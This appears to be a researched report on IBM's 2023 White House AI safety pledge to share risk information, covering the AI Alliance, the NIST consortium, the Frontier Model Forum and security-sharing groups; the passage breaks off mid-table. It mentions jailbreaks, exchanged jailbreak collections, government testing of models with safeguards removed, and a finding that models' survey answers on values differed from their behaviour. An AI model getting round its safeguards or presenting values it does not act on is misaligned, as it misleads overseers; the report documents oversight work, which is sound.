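# IBM's White House pledge to share AI risk information, and the AI Alliance

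## What IBM promised in September 2023

IBM is an American company that sells software, consulting and computing to businesses and governments, and trains its own language models, the Granite family. On 12 September 2023 it signed the White House's voluntary commitments, eight promises on AI safety, security and trust that the Biden administration was collecting from AI developers. In one of them, the information-sharing pledge, IBM promised to work toward sharing information about AI risks with other companies and with governments, and to set up or join a forum for shared safety standards. Three months later IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, a group that promotes openly available AI.

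Sixteen companies signed the commitments in three waves, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. IBM signed that September, along with Adobe, Cohere, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed in July 2024. By then, the White House was calling the commitments "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation" in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). Besides sharing risk information, the companies promised to attack their own models before release to find weaknesses (red-teaming), protect unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their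 models can and cannot do, research risks to society, and build AI for problems such as cancer detection and climate change.

### The wording of the information-sharing pledge

IBM signed the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, a document of about three pages. Its information-sharing pledge consists of a headline and one paragraph. In the headline, companies promise to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" on three subjects. The broadest is "trust and safety risks", which could cover almost anything. "Dangerous or emergent capabilities" are abilities a model turns out to have, sometimes to its developer's surprise, such as helping someone make a weapon or break into a computer system. The last subject is attempts to get around a model's safeguards, usually called jailbreaks.

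In the paragraph underneath, signatories "commit to establish or join a forum or mechanism" through which they can develop and adopt shared standards for frontier AI safety. "Frontier" usually refers to the most capable models of the day. As an example of such standards, the White House gave the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US standards agency NIST. The next sentence describes what else the forum might do, and it again uses a different verb.

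| Part of the pledge | Verb in the signed text | What the company owes |
|---|---|---|
| Share risk information with other companies | "work toward" | An effort |
| Share risk information with governments | "work toward" | An effort |
| Set up or join a forum for safety standards | "commit to" | A result |
| Pass risk information through that forum | "can facilitate" | Nothing definite |

Wang and colleagues later cut the pledge into the same four pieces when they scored the signatories.

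The only unconditional obligation in that sentence is to belong to a forum that works on standards. A company could fulfill it by joining a body that drafts testing guidelines, even if it never shared a report of a dangerous capability.

"Work toward" is harder to define. The soft wording is defensible because sharing "among" companies and governments takes at least two willing parties, so no signatory could have delivered it alone. But it also means there is no clear point at which a company has failed. Doing nothing would break the promise, but whether a company kept it by doing more than that is almost always arguable.

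The White House fact sheet announcing the September signatures made the promise firmer. In it, the eight companies "commit to sharing information" with the rest of the industry, governments, academics and civil society groups. This drops the signed text's "work toward" and widens the audience, since the signed text has companies only engage with civil society and academia "as appropriate". The fact sheet is weaker on content, though, because it covers best practices, attempts to circumvent safeguards and "technical collaboration" but omits dangerous and emergent capabilities.

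Press coverage repeated the firmer version. Axios reported in *More tech companies take White House AI safety pledge* that the companies were agreeing to share information about risks and vulnerabilities with each other and the federal government. Anyone who knew the pledge only from the news would think IBM had promised more than it had. The signed text is the fairer standard for judging IBM, because the fact sheet was the administration's summary.

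The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the July version of the commitments, contains the same pledge almost word for word. The September version adds one qualification, that the forum can share risk information "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". The mention of contractual obligations could matter a good deal for IBM, because its customers include banks, telecoms operators and healthcare organisations, and much of what it learns about AI failures presumably comes from inside their systems, under confidentiality terms. The qualification applies only to the sentence about what the forum can do, not to the main promise, but it still gives IBM a ready reason to keep client incidents out of any shared forum.

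### Which models the promises cover

The scope clause changed substantially between the July and September versions. In July, promises about particular models covered only models more powerful than the industry's frontier, which the White House identified as GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2. In September, they covered only models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the ...".

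Under the July wording, IBM would have promised almost nothing about its own models. It had introduced its first Granite language models in *Building AI for business* (2023), five days before it signed. They had 13 billion parameters (learned numbers) and fitted on a single graphics processor with 32 gigabytes of memory. IBM pitched them as more efficient than larger models and good at business tasks such as summarising and classifying documents. In the same announcement, IBM said it was offering selected clients Meta's Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, so Granite was not the largest model on IBM's platform.

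IBM has not tried to close that gap since. When IBM (2024) released Granite 3.0, it promoted the models on cost, which was 3 to 23 times lower than that of "large frontier models" in several early trials. Granite 4.2, released in August 2026, comes in versions with 3, 8 and 30 billion parameters, according to *IBM lance Granite 4.2*, a report on the French site Developpez.com.

If the clause is measured against IBM's own best model, it covers any new Granite model that outperforms everything IBM had before, however far it trails the industry's leading models. Wang and colleagues gave the September wording as one reason for judging each company on its flagship model. The drafters left unclear whether "current" means current on the day of signing or at each new release. If it means the day of signing, nearly everything IBM has released lately probably counts, because small models have improved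 so much since 2023. If it means at each release, only a new flagship counts, and the smaller versions of Granite 4.2 probably would not.

The clause doesn't require the models it covers to be the signatory's own; it uses the company's best model only as a standard of comparison. In August 2026 IBM (2026) announced that it was building OpenAI's frontier models, including GPT-5.6, into the platform its consultants use for clients. Read literally, the clause also covers those models, since they are presumably far more powerful than any Granite model. How much IBM would have to do for them is less clear, because the drafters mostly wrote the promises about particular models with the developer in mind. Red-teaming, for instance, applies to "major public releases of new models", and OpenAI, not IBM, releases GPT-5.6.

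The scope clause matters less for the information-sharing pledge, because it begins "Where commitments mention particular models" and the pledge mentions none. The omission looks deliberate, since the drafters wrote "within scope" or "in scope" in each of the promises on red-teaming, weight security, flaw reporting, watermarking and public reporting. On a plain reading, the pledge committed IBM to the same kind of effort as OpenAI or Google, covering whatever IBM knew about AI risks, including risks in models it had not built.

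IBM could reply that the paragraph under the headline concerns "frontier AI safety" and "advances in frontier capabilities", and that a company with a 13-billion-parameter model has no frontier capabilities to report. That argument has some force for the forum but much less for the headline, which doesn't use the word "frontier", and jailbreaks are a problem for small models too. IBM has a better argument in a sentence that the White House added to the opening paragraph in September, which recognises that AI companies have different responsibilities "depending on their roles in the AI development lifecycle". This would justify IBM in sharing less than OpenAI, because IBM had fewer alarming things to share, but it is hard to see how it could justify sharing nothing.

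### No deadline, no monitor, and an open-ended term

The signed text has no deadline, though the White House wrote in the fact sheet that the companies had chosen to take up the commitments "immediately". The text also provides for no body to check on progress and no penalty for falling short. Axios noted at the time that the promises were not legally binding.

Some of the other promises include a duty to publish. Companies are to report on significant new models within scope, for example, and to disclose their red-teaming procedures. The information-sharing pledge has no such duty, so outsiders might never learn whether a company kept it. Wang and colleagues call the lack of any monitoring or public reporting on implementation "a key design flaw" of the commitments as a whole. As a modest remedy, they suggest that each signatory publish what it has done about each promise, perhaps after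 six months.

That remedy is hard to apply to this pledge because companies should tell each other about things like working jailbreaks without telling the public. Wang and colleagues also accept that a company may lack the authority to reveal what it has passed to a government. But a company can normally disclose that it has a channel for sharing information, and with whom, without publishing what it shared.

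The commitments have no end date. Companies "intend" them to remain in effect until regulations on "substantially the same issues" come into force. That condition does not depend on who is president. In July the White House called the commitments "only a first step" toward binding obligations, and in September it described the new signatures as "an important bridge to government action".

There is still no federal regulation of that kind. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023 and President Trump later rescinded it, but as Wang and colleagues note, nobody undid the voluntary commitments. Three years after IBM signed, Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported that Congress was still at an impasse and that Trump still opposed federal AI legislation. Six developers, not including IBM, had instead signed a new voluntary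 accord. The more natural reading is that the 2023 commitments still apply to IBM. A company might argue that the European Union's AI Act meets the condition, since the White House text does not specify whose regulations count, but that seems a stretch for a promise made to the US government.

### What IBM said after the 2024 election

It is unclear whether IBM itself thinks so. The best evidence comes from *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, an article by FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology. After Trump's election victory in November 2024, FedScoop asked all 16 signatories whether they planned to stick to the commitments.

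Three companies indicated that they still stood by their commitments. A spokesperson for Scale AI wrote that it "intends to follow through on our White House voluntary commitments", Inflection told FedScoop that its commitments remained, and Nvidia's spokesperson said the company's position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI, Amazon and Salesforce sent general statements about working with government or building trustworthy AI. FedScoop printed no reply from Adobe, Apple, Cohere, Google, Meta, Palantir or Stability AI.

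IBM did reply, but its statement did not mention the commitments. Its spokesperson told FedScoop that IBM had always believed AI should be transparent and explainable, and that it would keep arguing for US policy that protects individuals "without creating burdensome regulations for American companies of all sizes". Its examples of what it opposed were "mandatory third-party audits" and "discussions of existential risk that aren't grounded in science or reality".

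FedScoop had asked about promises IBM had already made, but IBM responded with its views on laws that Congress might pass. The commitments never included mandatory audits; the closest thing in them is the promise to bring independent experts into red-teaming. IBM could therefore oppose such audits and still keep every promise it had signed, so it neither withdrew nor renewed its commitments in the statement. OpenAI, Amazon and Salesforce were no more direct, but Scale AI gave a direct answer in one sentence.

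IBM's other publications from around that time don't settle the matter. In a July 2024 press release renewing its support for the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a Vatican-backed pledge, IBM (2024) included the line "Delivering on our commitments is of paramount importance" and cited the AI Alliance as one of the ways it was doing so. That November, in a retrospective on its AI Ethics Board, IBM (2024) listed milestones from 2015 onward, including the launch of the AI Alliance in 2023 but not the White House signature. The retrospective also describes an internal "AI Baseline" of principles that IBM draws from regulations and voluntary commitments. These may include the White House commitments, but IBM doesn't name them.

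The most telling case is IBM's *Trustworthy AI at scale* (February 2025), which explains how the company's governance lines up with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments it signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024. IBM evidently saw value in accounting publicly for a voluntary pledge, but it didn't mention the one it had given the White House. This was normal among the September signatories. Wang and colleagues found material discussing the White House commitments from all seven of the July companies, but only from Salesforce in IBM's group. Since *Trustworthy AI at scale*, IBM appears to have published nothing that reaffirms or drops the White House commitments.

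## The AI Alliance as a place to share safety information

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance on 5 December 2023. Both companies had signed the White House commitments, but the launch announcement doesn't mention them. The Alliance still looks like an obvious way for IBM to meet the pledge's one firm obligation, which is to belong to a standards forum.

The founders wrote that "more collaboration and information sharing" would speed up innovation and help people find and reduce specific risks before a product's release. They also promised that members would "pool resources and knowledge to address safety concerns".

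Only one of the AI Alliance's six objectives was mainly about safety. It was to build benchmarks, evaluation standards and tools, including a "catalog of vetted safety, security and trust tools". The other five were to advance open models, encourage software for a wider range of AI chips, support AI skills and research, inform the public and policymakers, and run initiatives and events to promote open development. None of the six covered reporting dangerous capabilities, jailbreaks or incidents.

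The AI Alliance had 57 founding members, including IBM and Meta. Many were universities, and others were chipmakers such as AMD and Intel, or young AI companies such as Hugging Face, which runs the main website for publishing open models. Two US government bodies, NASA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), also joined. The NSF's director said researchers would get the Alliance's tools through the National AI Research Resource pilot, a government programme that gives academics computing power and data. This links the Alliance to government, but providing tools is different from sharing warnings about particular models.

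OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Nvidia were missing from the Alliance, and ITPro headlined its report *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?* Of the fifteen companies that had signed the White House commitments by then, only IBM, Meta and Stability AI were listed as members. This limited how much the Alliance could help IBM keep its pledge. The companies most likely to come across a dangerous new capability first were mostly outside it, so IBM could not use it to warn them or hear from them.

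### Safety project or lobby for open models

IBM and Meta described the Alliance as a collaboration on responsible AI, and Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, said its tools and knowledge would help "whether models are shared openly or not". The Alliance started with safety. *Our First Year*, its review of 2024, lists the safety work first and explains, "That's why we started here".

The Alliance's members also had an interest in keeping open models legal and popular, and some founding members were frank about this. The chief executive of Roadzen, an insurance technology company, contrasted the Alliance with AI "tightly controlled by a few entities", and ServiceNow's president said there was no room for a "winner-take-all approach".

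According to the AI Alliance's *AI Policy Advocacy Working Group*, the group's early policy work included comments on a Commerce Department inquiry into open models and on NIST's draft guidance about preventing the misuse of powerful models. The group also published a statement against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take safety precautions and report safety incidents to the state. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

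The Alliance generally objects that laws of this kind put too much responsibility on the original developer and ignore what others later do with a model. The objection has some merit, because a company that publishes its weights can't watch how people use them. But it is awkward to count the Alliance, which IBM co-founded, towards the pledge, because it campaigned against a bill that would have made it compulsory to share some risk information with a government.

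By 2026 the AI Alliance was blunter, warning on its trade association's membership page that "the other side is well-organized and well-funded" and that regulation could block open models. Members' dues are to pay for a publicity campaign, explainers, briefings for Congress and federal agencies, and a proposed policy framework for AI; the list doesn't include safety research. Both descriptions of the Alliance are accurate, but its lobbying now has a dedicated organisation and a stream of income.

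### Members, money and control

Only organisations can be members. The AI Alliance explains on its help site that individuals can apply to join a working group and anyone can contribute code to its public projects. Organisations join by invitation, according to the Alliance's *Join our community*, although the trade association advertises for paying members.

At the launch, IBM's Anthony Annunziata said members would form working groups over the following months and create a governing board and a technical oversight committee, according to TechRepublic's *Global AI Alliance Aims to Accelerate Responsible and Transparent AI Innovation*. A year later, the Alliance had 12 main working groups with more than 1,200 participants, and a steering committee to guide them.

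Membership has about quadrupled since the launch. It had passed 140 organisations in 23 countries by December 2024 and 180 organisations by June 2025. Stony Brook University's *The Next Era of the AI Alliance*, a notice for a July 2026 briefing, gives the latest precise figure of 205 organisations in 29 countries. Leading developers don't seem to have driven that growth. In late 2024, start-ups made up 35% of members, academic organisations 30%, and larger companies 19%.

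In June 2025 the AI Alliance (2025) announced that it had become two non-profits, named after the sections of the US tax code that cover them. The 501(c)(3) is a research and education charity. Donors to such charities can usually deduct their gifts from their taxes, and the law limits how much these charities can lobby. The 501(c)(6) is a trade association, which promotes its members' common business interests and can lobby much more freely. The Alliance described the charity as "registered", but in November 2026 the AI Alliance's *Blogs* page still carried a notice that the tax authorities had yet to recognise the body's charitable status.

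The charity charges no fees, but it expects members to contribute staff time or other resources to at least one working group or project. In early 2026, the AI Alliance charged association members between $1,250 a year for a company with fewer than 100 staff and $75,000 for an invited "anchor" member. Each tier included early access to research or a chance to review it early. This research is the only information the Alliance openly offers to some members before others, and the Alliance has never described it as covering risks or incidents. The Alliance has since renamed the tiers, and members in the most expensive one now get a seat on the committee that steers policy.

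Annunziata, who was IBM's director of AI open innovation, and an unnamed Meta representative were the founding co-chairs of both the charity's board and the association's. Successive versions of the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page show that this arrangement didn't last.

| Date | Charity board | Association board |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Annunziata and a Meta representative as co-chairs, with four other members | The same co-chairs, with two other members |
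| August 2026 | Annunziata as sole chairman, with five other members, none from Meta | Annunziata alone |
| Late November 2026 | The same five other members, with no chairman and nobody from IBM | Nobody listed |

An April 2026 press release already called Annunziata simply "Chairman of the AI Alliance", so Meta may have given up its seat before August. Meta no longer appears to have any part in running the organisation it co-founded, but the association still names it as a member, and the safety working group's page still lists a Meta employee as co-lead.

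IBM's position is harder to determine. The AI Alliance doesn't appear to have explained why Annunziata's name disappeared. The November page could be out of date, or the Alliance could have been between appointments. IBM still supplies important staff. The Alliance's head of technology, Dean Wampler, represented both IBM and the Alliance at an event in mid-2026, and its lead for Europe works from IBM's research laboratory in Zurich.

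### What the safety group has produced

Most of the Alliance's safety work has come from its Trust and Safety working group. Joe Spisak of Meta and Wampler of IBM lead the group, which meets for half an hour every two weeks, according to the AI Alliance's *Trust & Safety Working Group*. By the end of 2024 it had more than 230 participants from over 40 organisations.

*Evaluation of Generative AI*, an early article by the two leaders and another IBM employee (Spisak, Wampler and Bnayahu), sets out the group's purpose. It says that experts on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks had no "central place to aggregate their ideas" and weren't working with specialists in generative AI, and gives this as one of the key reasons for creating the Alliance. This is the closest anyone at the Alliance has come to describing a place where people would share what they know about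 dangerous capabilities.

They then set the more modest goals of raising awareness of safety work and developing better tools for testing models. They invited outsiders to propose tests in areas including cyberattacks, weapons acquisition and biological threats, and offered to publicise the best proposals in the Alliance's newsletter and on its website. They wrote that the goal was "NOT to create a standard for model evaluations". Instead, the group would pass some of its tests to MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that develops AI benchmarks, to be standardised there.

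That disclaimer matters because the pledge called for a forum that can develop and adopt shared standards. The Alliance can still reasonably claim to be one, since its founders promised "evaluation standards" at the launch and the trade association's remit includes industry standards. On safety testing, though, the group's own leaders saw it as contributing to someone else's standards process.

The Living Guide to Trust and Safety, one of the Alliance's first products, is a public collection of tools and advice for evaluating AI systems. It is the nearest thing to the catalogue of vetted tools that IBM and Meta had promised, though the Alliance calls it a "growing catalog" and doesn't describe any vetting process. IBM contributed at least three of the entries. Its AI Risk Atlas catalogues the kinds of risk that AI systems pose. Granite Guardian is a set of models that check users' prompts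 and a model's answers for risks from that atlas, and unitxt is a software library for preparing test data and running evaluations. The guide also covers Meta's Llama Guard, which does a similar job to Granite Guardian, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

In December 2024 the Alliance started a larger evaluation project to map what developers should test and match each item with a working test. The AI Alliance's *TSEI Overview* lists IBM's Risk Atlas and Granite Guardian among the sources for the map, along with work by Meta and MLCommons. The Alliance planned to add risks specific to fields such as finance and healthcare, with help from outside experts. It also released an early version of a free software package for running the tests.

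The same initiative includes Safety BAT, a public dashboard on Hugging Face that compares safety benchmarks with one another. If two benchmarks rank the same models in nearly the same order, a developer gains little by running both, so the dashboard helps people cover more risks with fewer tests. Safety BAT is a safety version of BenchBench, a tool from IBM's researchers. Any developer can use the dashboard, including those that never joined the Alliance.

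At the end of 2024 the AI Alliance published the results of a survey of its member organisations, which drew 110 responses. Spisak, Greco and colleagues reported the results in *The State of Open Source AI Trust and Safety*. Four of the eleven contributors worked at IBM Research and two at Meta. Respondents rated safety at about 8 out of 10 as a concern for their applications. They didn't trust the existing benchmarks, and their top request was better safety tests.

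Respondents said they learned about AI safety mainly from their own teams and NIST, and to a lesser extent from specialist vendors and cloud providers. The survey summary doesn't mention other Alliance companies. If members had regularly told each other about risks, other members would probably have appeared as a source, although the survey was small and its respondents weren't necessarily typical.

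Two-thirds also said they had not seen any use of AI that was too risky to deploy, which suggests that up to a third had. Companies could usefully tell each other what those uses were and what went wrong, but the write-up gives only the proportion.

IBM and Meta have also worked on safety testing with HydroX AI, a start-up in the working group that wanted better tests for high-risk industries, as Data Center Knowledge's *Meta, IBM Working With Startup to Test AI Model Safety* reported in 2024. Companies that build tests together probably learn about weaknesses in each other's models. Outsiders can't tell how much these companies learned this way, or whether any of it reached the wider membership.

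### No private channel for risks or incidents

The guide, the evaluation tools and the survey are all public, and they mostly cover categories of risk and how to measure them. To pass on a working jailbreak or a newly discovered dangerous capability, IBM would need restricted sharing, in which a limited group receives non-public information and agrees on how it may be used.

The Alliance appears to have no members-only channel of that kind. Only approved members and contributors can enter its workspace on the messaging service Slack, but people outside the membership can apply. The safety group's application page covers only how applicants' personal data is handled. It has no terms for confidential safety information and no procedure for reporting an incident.

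Members could raise problems informally on Slack or in the fortnightly meetings. But a half-hour call open to people from more than 40 organisations is a poor place to disclose a serious vulnerability, and IBM has other ways to contact a company it wants to warn. I suspect members have exchanged plenty of general experience through the Alliance but very little sensitive information.

### The turn to Project Tapestry

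On 8 April 2026 the Alliance launched a much more ambitious effort, Project Tapestry, to train advanced open models across many institutions and countries (AI Alliance, 2026). Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who had left Meta to co-found the start-up AMI Labs, joined as chief science adviser.

Each participant would train a copy of a shared model on its own data, then send only the updated weights to be merged with everyone else's. All participants would get the merged model back, and each could adapt it into a version that it owns. A hospital or government could therefore contribute to the shared model without handing over its records. However, a model can memorise private data and later reveal it, a problem Wampler raised in a talk described in the AI Alliance's *The Week AI Sovereignty Became an Engineering Discipline*.

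The first results came in September. BharatGen, an Indian AI project, and Monash University in Australia took part in trials at four sites in India, Australia and the United States, according to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*. With the total amount of training held constant, halving the number of merges made the result about a third worse. The Indian site had more computing power and finished its data early, so it absorbed only a couple of updates from its partner. Training at one site continued when another lost its connection.

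The Alliance also published a failed experiment, as it publishes everything else it shares. Its researchers trained models further on material from particular cultures, hoping to bring them closer to local values. Afterwards, the models answered surveys about values differently, but their behaviour in open-ended use didn't change significantly. This is arguably the project's most useful safety finding so far, because it is a reason not to judge a model's values by asking it about them.

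Safety is otherwise a small part of the Alliance's recent plans. In June 2025, "safety and governance" was one of its four main focus areas. After a webinar in July 2026, the Alliance summarised its direction in four takeaways: the case for open-source AI, the new association, Tapestry, and the ways to join. The five blog posts it published between August and early November 2026 were about those plans, Tapestry, or "sovereign" AI, meaning AI that a country or organisation controls itself.

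The Alliance started with safety, but by late 2026 safety was a minor part of what it chose to talk about. This doesn't prove that the safety work has stopped. The working groups could still be improving their tools without writing about it, and the Alliance still describes itself as "deeply focused on ensuring AI is safe".

Tapestry could eventually give the Alliance risk information of its own. Its organisers hope to begin a frontier-scale effort from summer 2027 if they can find the data, money and computing power. A model of that size would need testing for dangerous capabilities, and the results would be worth sharing with other developers and governments. The three workstreams planned for September to November 2026 were training across more sites, cultural alignment, and rules for managing data, and there was no separate workstream for dangerous capabilities.

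## IBM's channels to government and other industry bodies

The AI Alliance gives IBM no private way to warn the US government about a risk. IBM's main formal link to the government on AI safety is the US AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC), which NIST launched on 8 February 2024, five months after IBM signed the White House commitments. According to *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium* (Crouse, 2024), more than 600 organisations had expressed interest and NIST chose about 200. IBM joined, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, none of which belonged to the AI Alliance.

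### What members of AISIC sign up to

Each AISIC member signs a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement with NIST, the usual contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside organisation. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, members contribute "expertise, products, data, and/or models", and the agreement must name everyone who takes part, even informally. These agreements usually include confidentiality terms, so members could share non-public information through AISIC that they couldn't share in the Alliance's Slack workspace.

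The first members were to write guidelines that could feed into industry standards, build benchmarks for spotting harmful capabilities, and develop good ways to red-team models. AIwire's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute and 200-Member Consortium* reported that NIST also wanted to create a "sharing space" for everyone with a stake in AI. None of the published goals was for members to report the dangerous capabilities they found, so the plan was less like the pledge than it sounds.

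IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, offered similar help. "IBM is proud to support the institute through our AI technology and expertise," he said in a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *Over 200 US AI Firms Join Government’s Consortium on Safety*. He also praised the administration for making responsible AI a national priority, but didn't mention risk information or the promise IBM had made the previous September.

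IBM's membership in AISIC is still the best evidence that it kept the one firm commitment in the pledge, which was to join a standards forum. NIST set up AISIC partly to produce more guidance like the AI Risk Management Framework, which the White House had cited as an example of a shared standard. The AI Alliance is weaker evidence because the leaders of its safety group said they were not trying to set a standard for model evaluations.

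### The consortium after the Safety Institute

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which remains part of NIST. The consortium survived but seems to have gone quiet. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and invited new members, and in July it expected the group's activities to "resume in earnest" in August. FedScoop saw the group's new direction as part of a continuing shift away from safety.

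Most of the six new task groups deal with testing methods, documentation and draft standards, but two are closer to the risks in the pledge. One will work with IARPA, the research agency for US intelligence, on problems such as leaks of sensitive information and models' susceptibility to attack. The other, on chemical and biological security, restarts a group from the original consortium. Its members are to share insights on "emerging AI measurement and evaluation approaches", so they will be comparing ways to test for dangerous capabilities. NIST doesn't say that they will tell each other which models have these capabilities.

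It is unclear whether IBM is still a member. NIST sent all the original members with active contracts an amended agreement, which they must sign to accept the changes. IBM doesn't appear to have announced whether it signed.

If IBM did sign, it can say little about the consortium. NIST limits members to a fixed three-sentence statement and warns that it will take action against any that go further. Members can also repost NIST's announcements or send NIST a draft article for clearance. IBM's silence about its contribution is therefore only weak evidence that it contributes nothing.

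### Government access to models before release

OpenAI and Anthropic also joined AISIC, and in August 2024 the Safety Institute announced separate research and testing agreements with them. CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

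Under the May agreements, the government can test a model before and after its public release. Developers may also provide versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. This lets testers measure a model's capabilities without first finding a jailbreak. CAISI also leads a taskforce on testing AI for national security, with participants from more than ten agencies, so a serious finding could presumably reach many agencies outside NIST.

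IBM doesn't appear to have an agreement of this kind. It was one of 12 White House signatories missing from both rounds, along with Amazon, Apple, Meta and Nvidia.

CAISI may have had little reason to ask IBM for a testing agreement, since the agreements concern frontier models and IBM's are much smaller. IBM also publishes Granite's weights, so government testers can download a model and try to strip out its safeguards themselves. But that doesn't give them access before release, or IBM's own knowledge of what has gone wrong in testing or in customers' systems. The pledge covers that knowledge, and a testing agreement would at least have given IBM an obvious office to share it with.

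A newer channel to government also seems designed for the biggest developers. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order creating a voluntary 30-day window in which national security agencies can examine the models most capable of cyberattacks. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the companies that might take part, and noted that the order gave the government no power to block a release.

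### The Seoul commitments and IBM's response

In May 2024, around the AI summit in Seoul, IBM again promised to share information with governments. It was one of 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Under the text, available in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies promised to be open with the public about how they carry out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They "should still share" withheld details with trusted actors, including their home governments.

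This is more specific than the White House pledge, because a company that keeps a finding from the public on safety grounds is supposed to tell its government instead. But the wording is again soft, since companies only "should" share the rest with governments, whereas they "will" be transparent with the public.

IBM responded in February 2025 with *Trustworthy AI at scale*, which describes a four-step process for dealing with risks in Granite: data preparation, training and alignment, evaluation and screening for vulnerabilities, and continuous feedback. The paper doesn't identify whom IBM would tell outside the company if the screening found something dangerous.

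IBM's list of collaborations includes the AI Alliance, the Partnership on AI, joint laboratories with MIT and Notre Dame, and the Data & Trust Alliance, with which IBM and 18 other companies developed standards for recording where data comes from. IBM says the list is incomplete, and it omits AISIC, which the company had joined a year earlier. The document mentions working with governments only in general terms, as partners in shaping "AI metrics, standards and best practices", and describes no route for reporting a risk to them.

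### Groups that exchange methods

IBM co-founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, well before it made the pledge. The partnership brings companies together with academics and civil society groups, and it maintains guidelines for safely deploying foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products. These guidelines could help a company decide how to release a model, but they are poorly suited to alerting competitors to a newly discovered weakness.

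In July 2024 IBM also helped found the Coalition for Secure AI, alongside Google, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia and PayPal. The coalition aims to share open-source methods, standard frameworks and tools for building AI securely, according to DailyAI's *Big Tech AI names join the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI)* (2024). It is hosted by OASIS, an international standards body, so IBM can reasonably count it as another standards forum it belongs to, at least for security. But the coalition plans to make its output open to everyone, which makes it unsuitable for sharing a working jailbreak.

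### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum has the private channel that these groups lack. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023 with a mandate to set up secure ways for companies and governments to share safety information. Its members did not sign an information-sharing agreement until March 2025. The Forum had spent the previous year working out the agreement's scope with the members' lawyers and technical experts, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (2025).

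The agreement, which the Forum describes in *FMF Information Sharing*, covers information about three subjects: exploitable flaws in models, including jailbreaks; threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons. It overlaps considerably with the White House pledge.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (2026) reports that members have used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Members also have commercial reasons to share information. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* (2026) reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have used the Forum to share information about rivals that copy their models by training on the outputs.

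IBM doesn't appear to have joined the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum announced in May 2024 that Amazon and Meta had become members, but it doesn't seem to have announced the same about IBM. IBM may not have had a choice, because the Forum is for leading developers. Without membership, IBM can't use the Forum to learn about a jailbreak that might also work on Granite, or to pass on what its consultants see when clients use other companies' models. It would have to contact those companies one at a time.

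### The White House accord of September 2026

Several of the Forum's members made new promises to the White House in 2026. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all of this.

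In December the six companies set deadlines of 31 December 2026 for forming the internal teams and hiring the auditors, and 31 January 2027 for having minimum standards for their controls. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The part of the accord most relevant to the information-sharing pledge is an agreement to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices for AI safety. This is much like the forum that IBM and the others promised in 2023 to set up or join, but IBM is not part of the agreement. The accord does less to help companies share risk information, because the auditors report to each company's own board.

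IBM didn't sign the accord and doesn't appear to have commented on it. We can infer little about its attitude from this, since Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign either, and the accord is for companies that train and deploy frontier models. IBM objects to mandatory audits, but the accord's audits are voluntary, so that objection needn't have stopped it from signing.

### New arrangements for sharing security flaws

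IBM joined several new groups in 2026, all concerned with computer security. The best AI models can now scan a major open-source project and find vulnerabilities in minutes, according to the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that supports open-source software. Companies that find these flaws need to get them fixed before attackers find them.

| Arrangement | IBM's role | What passes through it |
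|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, led by Anthropic | Member by May 2026 | Flaws in widely used software, fixes and security practices |
| Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, run by OpenAI | Partner from June 2026 | Access to OpenAI's models for finding and confirming flaws |
| Akrites, run by the Linux Foundation | Founding member, June 2026 | Confidential reports of flaws in open-source software, and fixes |
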